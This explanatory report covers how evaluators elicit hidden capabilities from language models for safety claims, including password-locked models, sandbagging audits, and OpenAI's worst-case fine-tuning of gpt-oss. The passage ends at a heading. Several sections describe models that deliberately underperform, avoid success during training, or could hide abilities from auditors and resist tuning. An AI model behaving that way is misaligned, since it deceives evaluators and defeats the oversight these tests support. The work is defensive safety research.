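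They wanted to know whether different benchmarks would rank the models in the same order. Their measure, Kendall's tau, looks at every possible pair of models. Two benchmarks agree on a pair if the same model does better on both:

τ = (pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation and −1 means opposite rankings. The average tau between benchmarks was 0.52 for untuned scores and 0.76 for tuned scores. The 61 models form 1,830 pairs, so two typical benchmarks ranked roughly 440 pairs of models in opposite orders before tuning and roughly 220 after. Tau rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Showing untuned models five worked examples in the prompt raised the average to 0.61, which is part of the gain from tuning.

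Tuning might have produced this agreement artificially, by making the models more alike. Zhang and colleagues tested for this using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, on text from 2025, after the release of all the models. Among base models, perplexity before tuning predicted the rankings after tuning well, with an average tau of 0.78. The tuned rankings therefore seem to reflect something already in the models. For models trained to follow instructions, the average tau was only 0.51.

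The paper distinguishes a model's "potential", which is what it can achieve after preparation for a task, from its performance as deployed. It recommends measuring both, because an untuned test is still the right way to find out whether a model is ready to use as it is. Potential is the relevant measure for misuse when outsiders can tune the model. But the paper measures potential using one fairly light tuning method, and a determined misuser might get more out of the model.

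Much of the agreement also comes from larger models beating smaller ones. Among models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the average tau was 0.19 before tuning and 0.28 after. Among those with 9 to 10 billion, it rose from 0.15 to 0.43. Ranking two models of similar size on one benchmark after tuning will therefore not help a developer much in judging which is more capable in some other, dangerous field.

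The choice of benchmarks may also make the method look better than it is. Zhang and colleagues left out five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models, mostly very small ones, did not improve with tuning. Their results therefore apply to benchmarks on which tuning usually raises scores, and developers cannot assume that a new proxy benchmark will be one of these.

### Tuning without a training set

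Both of these methods need practice examples, which are scarce for dangerous tasks. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, propose a method that needs almost none. They call it test-time reinforcement learning alignment, and it has two stages:

1. The model practises on a single question with a known answer, and reinforcement learning rewards it for getting that question right. This teaches it the format of the task.
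2. The model answers each test question 32 times. Training treats its most common answer as correct and rewards the attempts that match it, so nobody has to supply the real answers.

The second stage depends on the most common answer being right fairly often. In Wang and Heckel's experiment on medical diagnosis, a small model trained without the first stage learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of cases. As a result, its answers agreed with each other, but only 25% were correct.

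Training on test questions normally counts as contamination, even without the answers. To see whether it inflated the scores, Wang and Heckel split MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, into two halves. They trained several models on one half, and the models scored almost the same on both halves. An evaluator who wants a tuned score from a held-out test can set aside half the questions in the same way.

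Wang and Heckel's main experiment compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics, with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned to reason better. In the published results, the fine-tuned versions scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. After Wang and Heckel gave every model the same alignment, the gap nearly disappeared. They conclude that many reported improvements in reasoning came from familiarity with the task.

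Some of the change could be due to different test conditions, because the scores before alignment came from other papers and those afterwards from Wang and Heckel's own tests. But they found a similar pattern in a small Llama model. Before alignment, the base version scored 0.6% on MATH500, which would have suggested that it could not do mathematics. After alignment it scored 40.5%, and the fine-tuned version's lead fell from 49 points to 6.

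DeepSeek-R1-Distill was an exception, because it stayed ahead after every model had received the same tuning. Its developer had trained it on the answers of a much stronger model, a process called distillation. Its lead suggests that distillation had added ability that a little tuning could not supply, and shows that equal tuning does not erase all differences between models.

The experiment closest to a dangerous-capability test used MIMIC-CDM, a benchmark in which a model reads a patient's records and chooses between four diagnoses. The benchmark has no training set, and making one would require doctors to label cases. Wang and Heckel used four labelled cases, one per diagnosis, for the first stage. The accuracy of Gemma-3-1B, a very small model, rose from 21.9% to 42.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. MedGemma-3-4B, a medical model, rose from 69.4% to 86%. Two small Qwen3 models reached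 about the same accuracy as human doctors.

That last result shows that untuned scores can badly understate what models can do in an expert field with an unfamiliar format, and many dangerous-capability tests involve both. It does not mean the models could do a doctor's job, because they received all the evidence at once, along with diagnostic criteria, whereas a doctor has to decide which examinations and tests to order.

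The method also weakens one argument a developer might make for a rule-out claim, that misusers could not repeat the developer's tuning because no training data is available. On tasks like these, someone with the weights would need only a list of questions and a few correct answers. The argument is stronger for tasks with long or open-ended answers. Wang and Heckel say that majority voting does not suit code, and they have not tried it on tasks where a model works through many steps with tools. A laboratory protocol would probably pose the same difficulty as code, because two good protocols can differ in most of their wording.

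### The choice of tuning data

Wang and Heckel argue for their method partly on the grounds that ordinary tuning gives unstable results. They tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four public reasoning datasets in turn, and its accuracy on MATH500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. With their own method, changing the example used in the first stage changed accuracy by less than one point. The comparison favours their method because replacing one example is a much smaller change than switching to a different dataset. The 16-point range still matters to anyone who relies on a tuned score.

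If a proxy benchmark has an indicative threshold of 60%, a range that wide could put the same model at 52% after tuning on one dataset and 68% after tuning on another. The usual error bars would not reveal this, because they cover only the uncertainty from the limited number of questions. A developer that tunes on one dataset and scores below the threshold has shown only that tuning on that dataset did not raise the model's score past it.

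This sensitivity to the tuning data makes it harder to compare models fairly, but it is useful information for a rule-out claim, because a misuser can pick whichever dataset works best. A developer could tune on several sources, publish every result, and base the claim on the highest. It should use validation questions to choose the best tuned version, then score that version once on the held-out test, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

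### From rankings to danger thresholds

Most of this evidence is about which model is better, while a capability threshold is an absolute level. For example, tuning might raise three models that score 30%, 40% and 50% to 45%, 52% and 58%, or to 62%, 66% and 70%. The ranking is the same in both cases, but none of the models reaches a threshold of 60% in the first case and all of them do in the second. Even a Kendall's tau of 1 would not show which case was true. Zhang and colleagues also point out that on older machine learning benchmarks, small changes in the test data often shifted absolute scores, which thresholds depend on, but left rankings largely intact.

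Rankings are more useful when the safety claim is a comparison, for example that a new open-weight model adds little to what people can already download. Equal tuning then matters a lot, because a difference in tuning can look like a difference in ability. In its comparison for the gpt-oss models, OpenAI tested a tuned model against untuned rivals.

Tuning every model similarly makes a comparison fair, but the amount of tuning may also be wrong for testing one model against a safety threshold. To rule out a dangerous capability, a developer needs to prepare the model as well as a realistic misuser could. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that their standard learning rate lowered the accuracy of several models, including Llama 3 8B, and had to use a smaller one for them. A developer that applied a standard recipe without checking could make its model look safer than it is.

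The results may also not fully apply to today's most capable models. The largest model in any of the three studies had 70 billion weights, and most had fewer than 15 billion. Frontier developers now train their models heavily on mathematics and question answering, so further practice on those tasks would probably add little, as it did for the newer models in the first study. But if a developer has kept material on dangerous tasks out of training, even a very capable model may be unfamiliar with a test of those tasks. Its untuned score could then be too low for the same reason the older models' scores were, though none of the three studies tested this.

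A learning curve would tell a developer more about a threshold than a ranking does. *No Second Run* fits one by testing a model repeatedly as tuning proceeds:

s(N) = b + k × log₁₀(N/N₀)

Here s is the score after N units of tuning data, b is the score at the first test, after N₀ units, and k is the gain from each tenfold increase in data. *No Second Run* uses the equation to compare how quickly models learn, but a developer could also solve it for the amount of data a model would need to reach a threshold. If a model scored 45% after 1,000 examples and gained 8 points with each tenfold increase, it would reach 60% at about 75,000 examples. The developer could then ask whether someone trying to misuse the model could obtain that many. The estimate would hold only for the same kind of data, and only if each tenfold increase kept adding 8 points well beyond the amounts the developer had tried.

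## Experiments that measure how much ability tuning recovers

In the equal-tuning studies, nobody knew how much ability the models had before tuning, so researchers had nothing to check the tuned scores against. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to hide an ability they have already measured, then measuring how much of it tuning restores. They can also record how many examples, how many trained weights or how much computing time the tuning needs, which helps show whether someone misusing the model could repeat it.

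### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models that show their full ability only when the prompt contains a password. Without it, they answer like a much weaker model. The score with the password is therefore the score a tester without it should be able to reach by tuning.

The researchers locked models with about 7 billion weights on four tasks: writing code, competition mathematics, explaining the mistake in a piece of code, and MMLU. On the first three, which need long answers, one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden ability, and 512 worked little better than four. MMLU needed a few hundred, perhaps because a multiple-choice answer carries less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise.

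The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on demonstrations from Llama 7B, which often made mistakes, ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their true ability, however many examples they trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues think this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. On the explanation task, the model stayed far below its true ability even when trained on correct reference answers, probably because it could not imitate them well. Training on answers from the strong model whose behaviour the lock concealed closed the gap, but testers of a real model don't have such answers.

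A tester who saw only that the learning curve leveled off might conclude that the model had reached its limit, when the demonstrations could be limiting the score instead.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested reinforcement learning for cases where a tester has no good demonstrations but can tell right answers from wrong ones. It recovered most of the hidden ability on code and explanations, because the locked models still got some answers right and training could build on those. It recovered much less on mathematics, where the locked models imitated a model so weak that they produced few correct answers to reward. Exploration hacking, in which a model avoids success on purpose during training, would have the same effect, but these models were not doing that.

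Tuning also recovered ability beyond the examples used. Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics unlocked the other branches, even when each branch had its own password. On MMLU, the effect varied by subject. Demonstrations from a field where the model had never been locked recovered much less, so a tester seems to need examples on which the model is underperforming.

### Prompting compared with tuning

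These locks are a poor guide to how tuning compares with prompting, because the researchers did not try to make them resist clever prompts. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 paper by Hofstätter and colleagues, compared the two methods directly, using password-locked models and "circuit-broken" models, whose hidden abilities are harder to recover. On multiple-choice questions, prompting could recover the hidden ability in both kinds of model. On code-writing tasks, only tuning could recover it in the circuit-broken models.

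A newer comparison is less favourable to tuning. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports the accuracy that several methods recovered from Mistral models of both kinds. Each kind had a base version and an "instruct" version, which was also trained to follow instructions.

| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
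|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Tuning with LoRA | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Tuning all weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |

On the password-locked models, tuning recovered much less ability than five worked examples did. Its results also varied widely over five repeats on the base model, with a reported spread of ±12 points for LoRA and ±17 points for full tuning. On the circuit-broken base model, tuning recovered about twice as much as the worked examples. No method recovered the most ability on all four models, so a developer that relied on any one method would sometimes have missed most of the ability.

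Even the best result in each column can underestimate the model's ability. On the circuit-broken instruct model, the highest score in the table is 34.0%, but the paper's own method, which adjusts selected parts of the network, reached 39.2%. A claim that rules out an ability is safer when based on the best of several methods than on tuning alone, but it still needs a safety margin.

Methods that leave a model's weights unchanged may also recover as much ability as tuning does. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes one that alters a model's internal activity as it runs. It matched tuning on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, and it also worked on three models with hidden coding ability. It was less dependable on models whose prompts induced them to underperform, where it recovered between 24% and 100% of the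 ability. Developers can use such a method to check tuning, since a higher score than tuning produces would mean that tuning had left some ability unrecovered.

### Testing models without knowing which are hiding something

In all these experiments, the testers knew that the model had a hidden ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which the testers weren't told which models had one. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Two were password-locked on some tests, and the other three were not locked but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A separate blue team had to identify the locked models.

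At first the blue team was not allowed to train the models. It spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, but classified only one of the five correctly. It flagged all three honest models as locked and missed one of the two locked ones. The researchers then gave it another 80 person-hours and let it tune each model on up to 16 demonstrations written by Claude Opus 4.1. It classified two correctly, which was still worse than guessing.

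Tuning was much better at recovering the locked models' ability than at identifying which models were locked. One correct demonstration of the test task was enough to restore their full performance. But tuning sometimes raised the scores of models that had not been locked too, so a rise did not prove that a model had been locked.

That ambiguity matters less for a rule-out claim than it did in the game, because a developer only needs to know how well the model can do. One demonstration can't teach a model much, so if it lifts the score past the threshold, the model very probably had the ability already, whatever was suppressing it.

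Two easier kinds of training did not remove the sandbagging. One trained the models not to refuse, and the other trained them on other tests where they were not sandbagging. The first result suggests that helpful-only models, which may have lost their refusals, can still underperform on particular tests. The second is similar to Redwood's example of a model that sandbags on one dangerous task out of ten. Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers tune on examples of the test task itself.

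### How small a change is enough

The number of examples is one measure of how hard an ability is to bring out. Another is how many of the model's weights have to change. Researchers can train a few weights, leave the rest alone, and compare the result with full tuning:

share of gap recovered = (score with few weights trained − untuned score) / (fully tuned score − untuned score)

If a model scores 40% untuned, 55% after limited tuning and 70% after full tuning, limited tuning has recovered half the gap.

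*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a paper led by Donoway, found that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights could recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of weights, a tiny part of a model with billions. The share recovered followed an S-shaped logistic curve as the number of trained weights grew. This pattern held across different tasks, model families and sizes.

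The proposed explanation is that the trained weights encode a way to reach knowledge elsewhere in the model, since a hundred weights are too few to hold much knowledge themselves. If so, the number of trained weights a gain requires could help distinguish eliciting from teaching. A gain that needs very few probably reflects latent ability, while one that needs many may involve storing something new.

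In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train only 13 parameters (26 bytes) in a version of Qwen2.5 with about 7 billion weights. The model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 76% to 91%. With 120 trained parameters, it reached 95%.

Some of that gain may come from the test conditions, because the same untuned model scores 88.2% on GSM8K elsewhere in the paper. Harder tests give more convincing evidence. The model's average score across six mathematics benchmarks was 40.3% untuned, 50.1% with 13 trained parameters and 55.2% after full tuning, so training 13 parameters recovered about two-thirds of the gain from full tuning.

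Supervised tuning did much worse with so few trained parameters, scoring 83% on GSM8K with 13 and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model learning from demonstrations has to learn their wording as well as what makes them correct, while a reward depends only on whether the answer is right. A small supervised run that fails is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

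The researchers also found that larger models needed smaller changes to reach 95% of their best performance. If that holds for dangerous skills, latent abilities will take smaller changes to unlock as models grow. But Qwen needed fewer trained parameters than Llama at every scale, and the researchers think Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. A developer that had kept dangerous material out of training might see a smaller effect.

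### Checking that the measures detect prior ability

A large gain from a small change suggests latent ability, but a direct test is better evidence. For such a test, Donoway and colleagues first taught models a skill, such as multiplication, then measured how much information the models needed for a related task. That amount fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Because the researchers had added the prior ability themselves, this is good evidence that excess description length is sensitive to it.

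They also measured how much information each trained weight could absorb before limited tuning fell behind full tuning. The limit was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per weight when tuning elicited an ability and more than 1 bit when it taught one. The exact values are still uncertain, and the measure depends on the training method. So far it applies only to supervised tuning, so developers cannot yet use it for the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models.

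A simple calculation from the same paper shows why teaching can need so much more data. Suppose a task requires *n* separate facts, each training example contains one of them at random, and the model has to see every fact at least once. The expected number of examples is

n × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

For 50 facts, that is about 225 examples. A model that already knows the facts may need only one example to show which of its abilities the task requires. The 2026 paper *Bits That Count* reports this kind of difference across arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. A few bits from a single example often recovered a large part of a model's best performance.

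Another approach is to tune a model without correct answers. If it improves almost as much as a model tuned with them, the second model cannot have learned much from the answers. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* tuned base models on their own predictions over several rounds, checking that the predictions were logically consistent. With about 2,000 examples, this recovered 91% to 99% of the gain from tuning on correct answers, but it fell further behind with about 30,000.

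This evidence is useful because nobody had hidden the models' abilities. Most of the gain from a modest amount of tuning came from abilities the models already had, while the extra gain from a large labelled dataset probably came partly from new learning. A developer could run the same comparison on a proxy benchmark to estimate how much of the gain from tuning came from latent ability.

### What eight hours of computing can add

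A misuser can also use methods other than tuning. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of improving a hacking agent on a fixed budget of eight hours on one H100, a chip for running AI models. The computing cost less than $36. The agent used Qwen2.5-Coder, a model with 32 billion weights. Its tasks came from InterCode CTF, a set of "capture-the-flag" exercises, written for high school students, in which the solver has to find a hidden piece of text.

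In the paper's main result, the success rate rose by more than 40% in relative terms, from 58% to a little over 80%. The paper's counts of unsolved tasks, out of 36 in the held-out test, show where the improvement came from.

| Change to the agent | Average tasks unsolved |
|---|---|
| None, one attempt | 16.2 |
| Self-training for 5 passes through the data, one attempt | 16.8 |
| Self-training for 10 passes, one attempt | 16.6 |
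| Improved scaffold, one attempt | 13.3 |
| Ten attempts | 7.0 |
| Ten attempts, rewriting the prompt after each failure | 6.7 |

For self-training, the researchers had the agent attempt a separate set of 54 tasks, then tuned it on its 33 successful attempts. By these counts, its success rate on a single attempt did not improve. But Wei and colleagues report, from their plotted success rates, that the version trained for five passes consistently beat the original. The benefit was small at best, and self-training took 7.1 of the eight hours, leaving time for only three attempts at the test. Longer self-training also made the agent more likely to get stuck repeating one approach.

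Almost all the improvement came from repeated attempts. Rewriting the prompt added a little more, and Wei and colleagues rate it the most dangerous of the methods they tested. The whole budget would cover about 33 ordinary attempts or 15 with a rewritten prompt.

Evaluators usually describe the effect of repeated attempts with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If *c* out of *n* recorded attempts were correct, it is

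pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. An agent that succeeds in 3 of 12 attempts has a pass@1 of 25% but a pass@4 of about 75%, with no change to the model. A developer that reports a tuned score from one attempt per task may therefore still be well below what an attacker could achieve.

Repeated attempts help only if the attacker can start again and recognise success. Someone decoding a stolen file can do both, but a login page may lock the account after a few wrong guesses. In that case the attacker has to improve the agent beforehand, so better scaffolds and tuning matter more. In biology, a novice may not be able to tell which of ten laboratory protocols would work.

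The researchers tested self-training, prompt rewriting and scaffold improvement only on InterCode CTF, so there is no evidence that those gains carry over to other benchmarks. They tested repeated attempts and longer attempts on two harder benchmarks as well, NYU CTF and Cybench, and report that both helped, though longer attempts helped only slightly. Letting the agent take 30 steps instead of 10 reduced the average number of unsolved tasks from 194.9 to 193.2 out of 200 on NYU CTF and from 38.0 to 37.5 out of 40 on Cybench, compared with a drop from 18.7 to 15.1 on InterCode CTF.

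Attackers could also do more than the budget allowed. The experiment used simple methods and excluded outside help, such as demonstrations from a stronger model. It is most useful to a safety framework as a comparison between methods. On these tasks, an evaluator with eight hours to spend would have learned more about the danger from repeated attempts than from this kind of tuning.

### Using tuned scores as forecasts

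A developer may also want to know whether its next model will reach a threshold. By tuning weaker models, Snell and colleagues could forecast the abilities of models trained with roughly two to four times as much compute, depending on the task.

Saved copies from a single training run worked as well for this purpose as separate models of different sizes. If an ability were going to appear just as a run finished, a developer with the same lead could predict it about 23% of the way through if the task behaved like MMLU, but only after 53% if it behaved like CommonsenseQA. A developer planning a tenfold increase in compute could not get a reliable forecast before the run began, and would have to keep tuning and testing copies during the run.

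The forecasts also have wide margins of error. The estimate of 325 billion weights for the APPS programming problems had a range of about 250 to 500 billion. On GSM8K, one forecast narrowly missed, even though another made from weaker models had succeeded. A developer using this method to schedule safeguards should plan for the early end of the range.

A score can rise after tuning for reasons unrelated to the coming ability. On GSM8K, a model that always gave the most common answer in the training data would score 2.6%, and the researchers added a term to their equation to account for such gains. They do not know why tuning makes abilities appear earlier. It may bring out something the model already has, or speed up a change that further pretraining would have caused anyway. They also warn that tuning on one task may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills, and this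 is a serious limitation for cyber thresholds.

### From artificial to natural hidden abilities

A password lock is probably one of the easier obstacles to remove. The model only has to learn a simple rule about when to perform well, whereas natural underperformance may depend on the context in more complicated ways. In most of their experiments, Greenblatt and colleagues had trained the model to do the task well shortly before or while locking it, so the hidden behaviour may have been unusually easy to reach. The locked models also imitated weak but genuine attempts at the task, which reinforcement learning could reward, but a real model might never make such attempts.

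The researchers checked part of this with very small models (18 million weights) that learned a lock from the start of training rather than later. These models needed two to four times as many examples to unlock. The result is reassuring about locks, but the task was a toy one and the researchers had still put the hidden ability there themselves.

Nobody can check whether a tuned score has reached the ceiling of a natural ability, because there is no password that unlocks the full ability for comparison. But a developer could use an artificial case to test its evaluation team. It could train a copy of its model to do a harmless task well only when given a password, using the same format as its proxy benchmark, then ask the team to recover the ability without the password. If the team failed, its low scores on the dangerous task would not support a rule-out claim. If it succeeded, the developer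 would know that the team's method can remove at least one kind of obstacle, which is better evidence than accompanies most tuned scores.

Deliberate concealment is harder to imitate. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model that decides to sandbag might be easier to catch, because its written reasoning could reveal the plan, or harder, because it could resist the tuning. Their locked models neither revealed such a plan nor resisted tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues did not consider a developer that hides abilities from auditors and tries to make tuning fail. An outside evaluator who must allow for this cannot assume that one demonstration, or even several hundred, would be enough to recover the hidden abilities.

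## OpenAI's worst-case tuning of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two language models whose weights anyone can download and modify. Before the release, it tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a method it calls malicious fine-tuning. It chose these two areas because it thought tuning might lift the model to OpenAI's High threshold there. Unlike the researchers who tuned password-locked models, OpenAI had no known full score to check its result against.

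Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They object that developers of earlier open-weight models estimated harm by how often a model refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates describe only the model as released, and a determined attacker can retrain it.

### The assumed misuser

Wallace and colleagues imagined a misuser with strong technical skills, good reinforcement learning software, the ability to collect data on dangerous tasks, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This misuser could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of further training on it. OpenAI simulated this misuser with its own most effective reinforcement learning methods, so it probably had more engineering skill than almost anyone who would download the model.

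The budget is large but not out of proportion to the model. A million dollars would buy about 220,000 hours on an H100 chip at about $4.50 an hour, the price implied by the eight-hour hacking experiment. Training gpt-oss-120b took about ten times as many, 2.1 million hours, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

Some realistic actors have more resources than this. METR (2025), which reviewed the method before the release, gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining for its own purposes and then publishes the weights. A misuser could build on that work without paying for the retraining. OpenAI's threat model did not include this case, and METR was not asked to assess it.

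Wallace and colleagues first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none, without losing general ability. They then trained it on tasks in the dangerous field being studied, giving it a web browser for biology and both a browser and a computer terminal for cybersecurity. Because gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, they expected targeted gains rather than a large jump in general ability.

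OpenAI did not tune gpt-oss for AI self-improvement, the third area in its framework. It considered the model far from High capability in that area and thought a little more training was unlikely to change that.

### Training and test sets for biology

The biology training data included several published benchmarks:

- the biology questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test
- the biology and chemistry sets of WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy
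- Cloning Scenarios, one of the subsets of LAB-Bench
- BioLP-bench, which tests understanding of laboratory protocols

OpenAI added its own unpublished datasets. One covered tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down, and came from work with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents. Others covered organic chemistry. The mix also included the data OpenAI had used to train its Deep Research product to browse the web.

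In early experiments, gpt-oss was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Wallace and colleagues therefore had o3 insert errors into protocols from the internet, then trained gpt-oss to find them. METR had recommended training data closer to ProtocolQA, the main test of this skill, and counts the new dataset as OpenAI's response.

The list of training sets includes none of the tests used for scoring, but the training prepared the model for some of those tests much more than for others.

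| Test used for scoring | Closest training data | What was new to the model |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, from LAB-Bench | Protocols with errors inserted by o3; BioLP-bench; another LAB-Bench subset | The questions, but not the kind of task |
| TroubleshootingBench | The same protocol data | The questions and the protocols, but not the kind of task |
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | A tacit-knowledge dataset made with the same firm | The questions |
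| Gryphon Free Response | The same tacit-knowledge dataset, and training against refusals | The questions |
| SecureBio's four tests | General biology questions from GPQA and WMDP | The questions, which an outside organisation supplied |

ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios belong to the same benchmark family, but that probably matters less than OpenAI's deliberate training on ProtocolQA's task, using protocols with inserted errors. Because ProtocolQA uses published protocols, some of them could also have appeared in the training data, even if the errors were different.

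This familiarity strengthens a rule-out claim, though it would have weakened a rule-in claim, because a model that passed the expert baseline might only have learned to recognize errors written by o3. But if o3's errors were easier to spot than real ones, the practice may have prepared the model badly for the test.

OpenAI created TroubleshootingBench to get questions that no model could have seen. Scientists with PhDs wrote out protocols they had used in the laboratory that were not available online. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to change at least several steps. They wrote three questions for each protocol, introducing a mistake and describing the failed result. OpenAI kept 52 of the more than 100 protocols. Twelve other experts answered one question per protocol, and the models answered the same 52.

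A fresh test removes contamination from pretraining, but a model with a browser can still look up answers during the test. OpenAI blocked sites that might contain them, and people reviewed the attempts that an automated check flagged as possible cheating. OpenAI also reran o3 on ProtocolQA with a block list. Leaked answers would make gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was, which is a safe error when the aim is to rule out danger. But if o3 had found answers online, its inflated score would have made gpt-oss look weaker by comparison. METR adds that an early version of ProtocolQA overestimated performance, and that OpenAI fixed it and retested every model.

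### Results for biology

OpenAI compared the tuned model with human experts and with a version of o3 that did not refuse. It had already judged o3 to be below High.

| Test | Expert baseline | Tuned gpt-oss against experts | Tuned gpt-oss against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | About 20% | Above | Below |
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | 63% (80th-percentile expert); 80% (experts' most common answers) | Above the first, below the second | One point above |
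| ProtocolQA | 42% (median expert); 54% (higher baseline) | Below both | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | Below | Below |

The comparisons with o3 come from a paper by Wallace and colleagues, who tested a near-final version of gpt-oss. OpenAI's model card, which covers the release version, also ranks o3 first on tacit knowledge. The paper describes the 54% baseline as the score of the 80th-percentile expert, while the model card describes it as the experts' consensus score.

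On Gryphon Free Response, the released model scored about zero because it refused every question, while the tuned model scored above the experts. A developer that reported only the untuned score would have badly understated the model's ability. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to the browsing tool, so a helpful-only version with a browser might have shown much of the same ability without any biology training.

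By contrast, the model had been trained specifically on finding errors in protocols and still did worse than experts on both tests of that skill. This is the most important result for the rule-out claim, although the tests are small. With 52 questions, the 95% margin of error on a score near 36% is about 13 points either way. Even if the expert baseline were exact, a model would have to score about 24% or less to be clearly below it. The baseline is also uncertain, because the 80th percentile of 12 experts is roughly the third-best expert's score.

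Wallace and colleagues also tried giving the model more computation by having it answer the multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge several times and taking its most common answer. This did not raise the score. Repeated attempts had been the best way to improve the hacking agent in the eight-hour experiment, but that agent could check whether an attempt had succeeded.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks from new technology, supplied four more tests. They covered knowledge needed to work with certain pathogens, common methods in molecular biology, virology troubleshooting, and specialist questions that only a few experts could answer. On average, tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 on these tests, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model, with browsing.

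SecureBio's scores support a rule-out claim less strongly than OpenAI's own tests did. If the tuned model performs as well as o3, there is no safety margin, and any mistake in classifying o3 applies to gpt-oss too. SecureBio also gave the model longer tasks and had people probe it by hand. According to OpenAI's model card, the tuned model was less reliable than o3 on this wider set of tests, and its work had less depth.

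### Whether filtering had hidden some ability

OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved the text from several biology-related datasets. Someone seeking to misuse the model might therefore make it more capable by training it on the missing material. To estimate how much, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model whose biology data had not been halved. The two did about equally well on general tests and, after anti-refusal training, on biology tests.

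Wallace and colleagues suggest that a misuser may not get quick gains from further pretraining on biology. The comparison between gpt-oss and o4-mini is weak evidence for that, because the models differ in other ways and o4-mini's results do not show what gpt-oss could do after training on the documents that the filter removed. Wallace and colleagues list this as a limitation, since many harmful capabilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning.

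*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* offers indirect evidence that filtering can be easy to undo. It reports that fine-tuning could in some cases quickly recover knowledge that developers had excluded. It studied specialised models of biological sequences, so the finding may not carry over to a language model. But training gpt-oss on a limited set of additional documents would cost far less than training such a model from scratch, and probably falls within the budget that Wallace and colleagues assumed. Of the experiments they didn't run, this seems the most important for biology.

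### The split for cybersecurity

For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues used separate sets of capture-the-flag challenges for training, validation and final scoring. They trained the model on the 264 high-school, college and uncategorised challenges. They used Cybench, a separate public benchmark, to decide when to stop training, and saved the professional-level challenges for the final score.

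A model can keep improving on its practice tasks after it stops improving on new ones. Testing on Cybench could show when that happened without using up the final test. Wallace and colleagues also removed Cybench challenges that overlapped with the other sets.

"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" does not report the tuned model's scores on the high-school and college challenges, because the model had trained on them. OpenAI's model card shows other models' results on the college challenges but also omits the tuned model's. The gain from tuning is therefore visible at only one level of difficulty.

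OpenAI gave the model 16 attempts at each professional challenge and used them to estimate pass@12. Tuning raised the score slightly, but the change was within the margin of error. The tuned model scored 3 points below o3.

The other test was a set of five cyber ranges, simulated networks where the model has to carry out a whole multi-step operation. OpenAI rated four of the ranges as easy. Every model scored 0% on them without hints. The paper implies that some models succeeded once they had a rough plan, but OpenAI's model card reports that none solved any range even with one.

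Wallace and colleagues treat poor performance on the ranges as a strong sign that a model lacks skills it would need for autonomous attacks. They expect that a human professional could solve all five. OpenAI ran 30 trials per evaluation, which limits the claim somewhat. Thirty straight failures on one range would still be consistent with a true success rate of about 9.5%, and at that rate someone with 12 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 70% of the time. Failure on all five ranges makes such a high rate less likely. Scores of zero before and after tuning also don't show whether tuning brought the model closer to success.

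### Why tuning added so little

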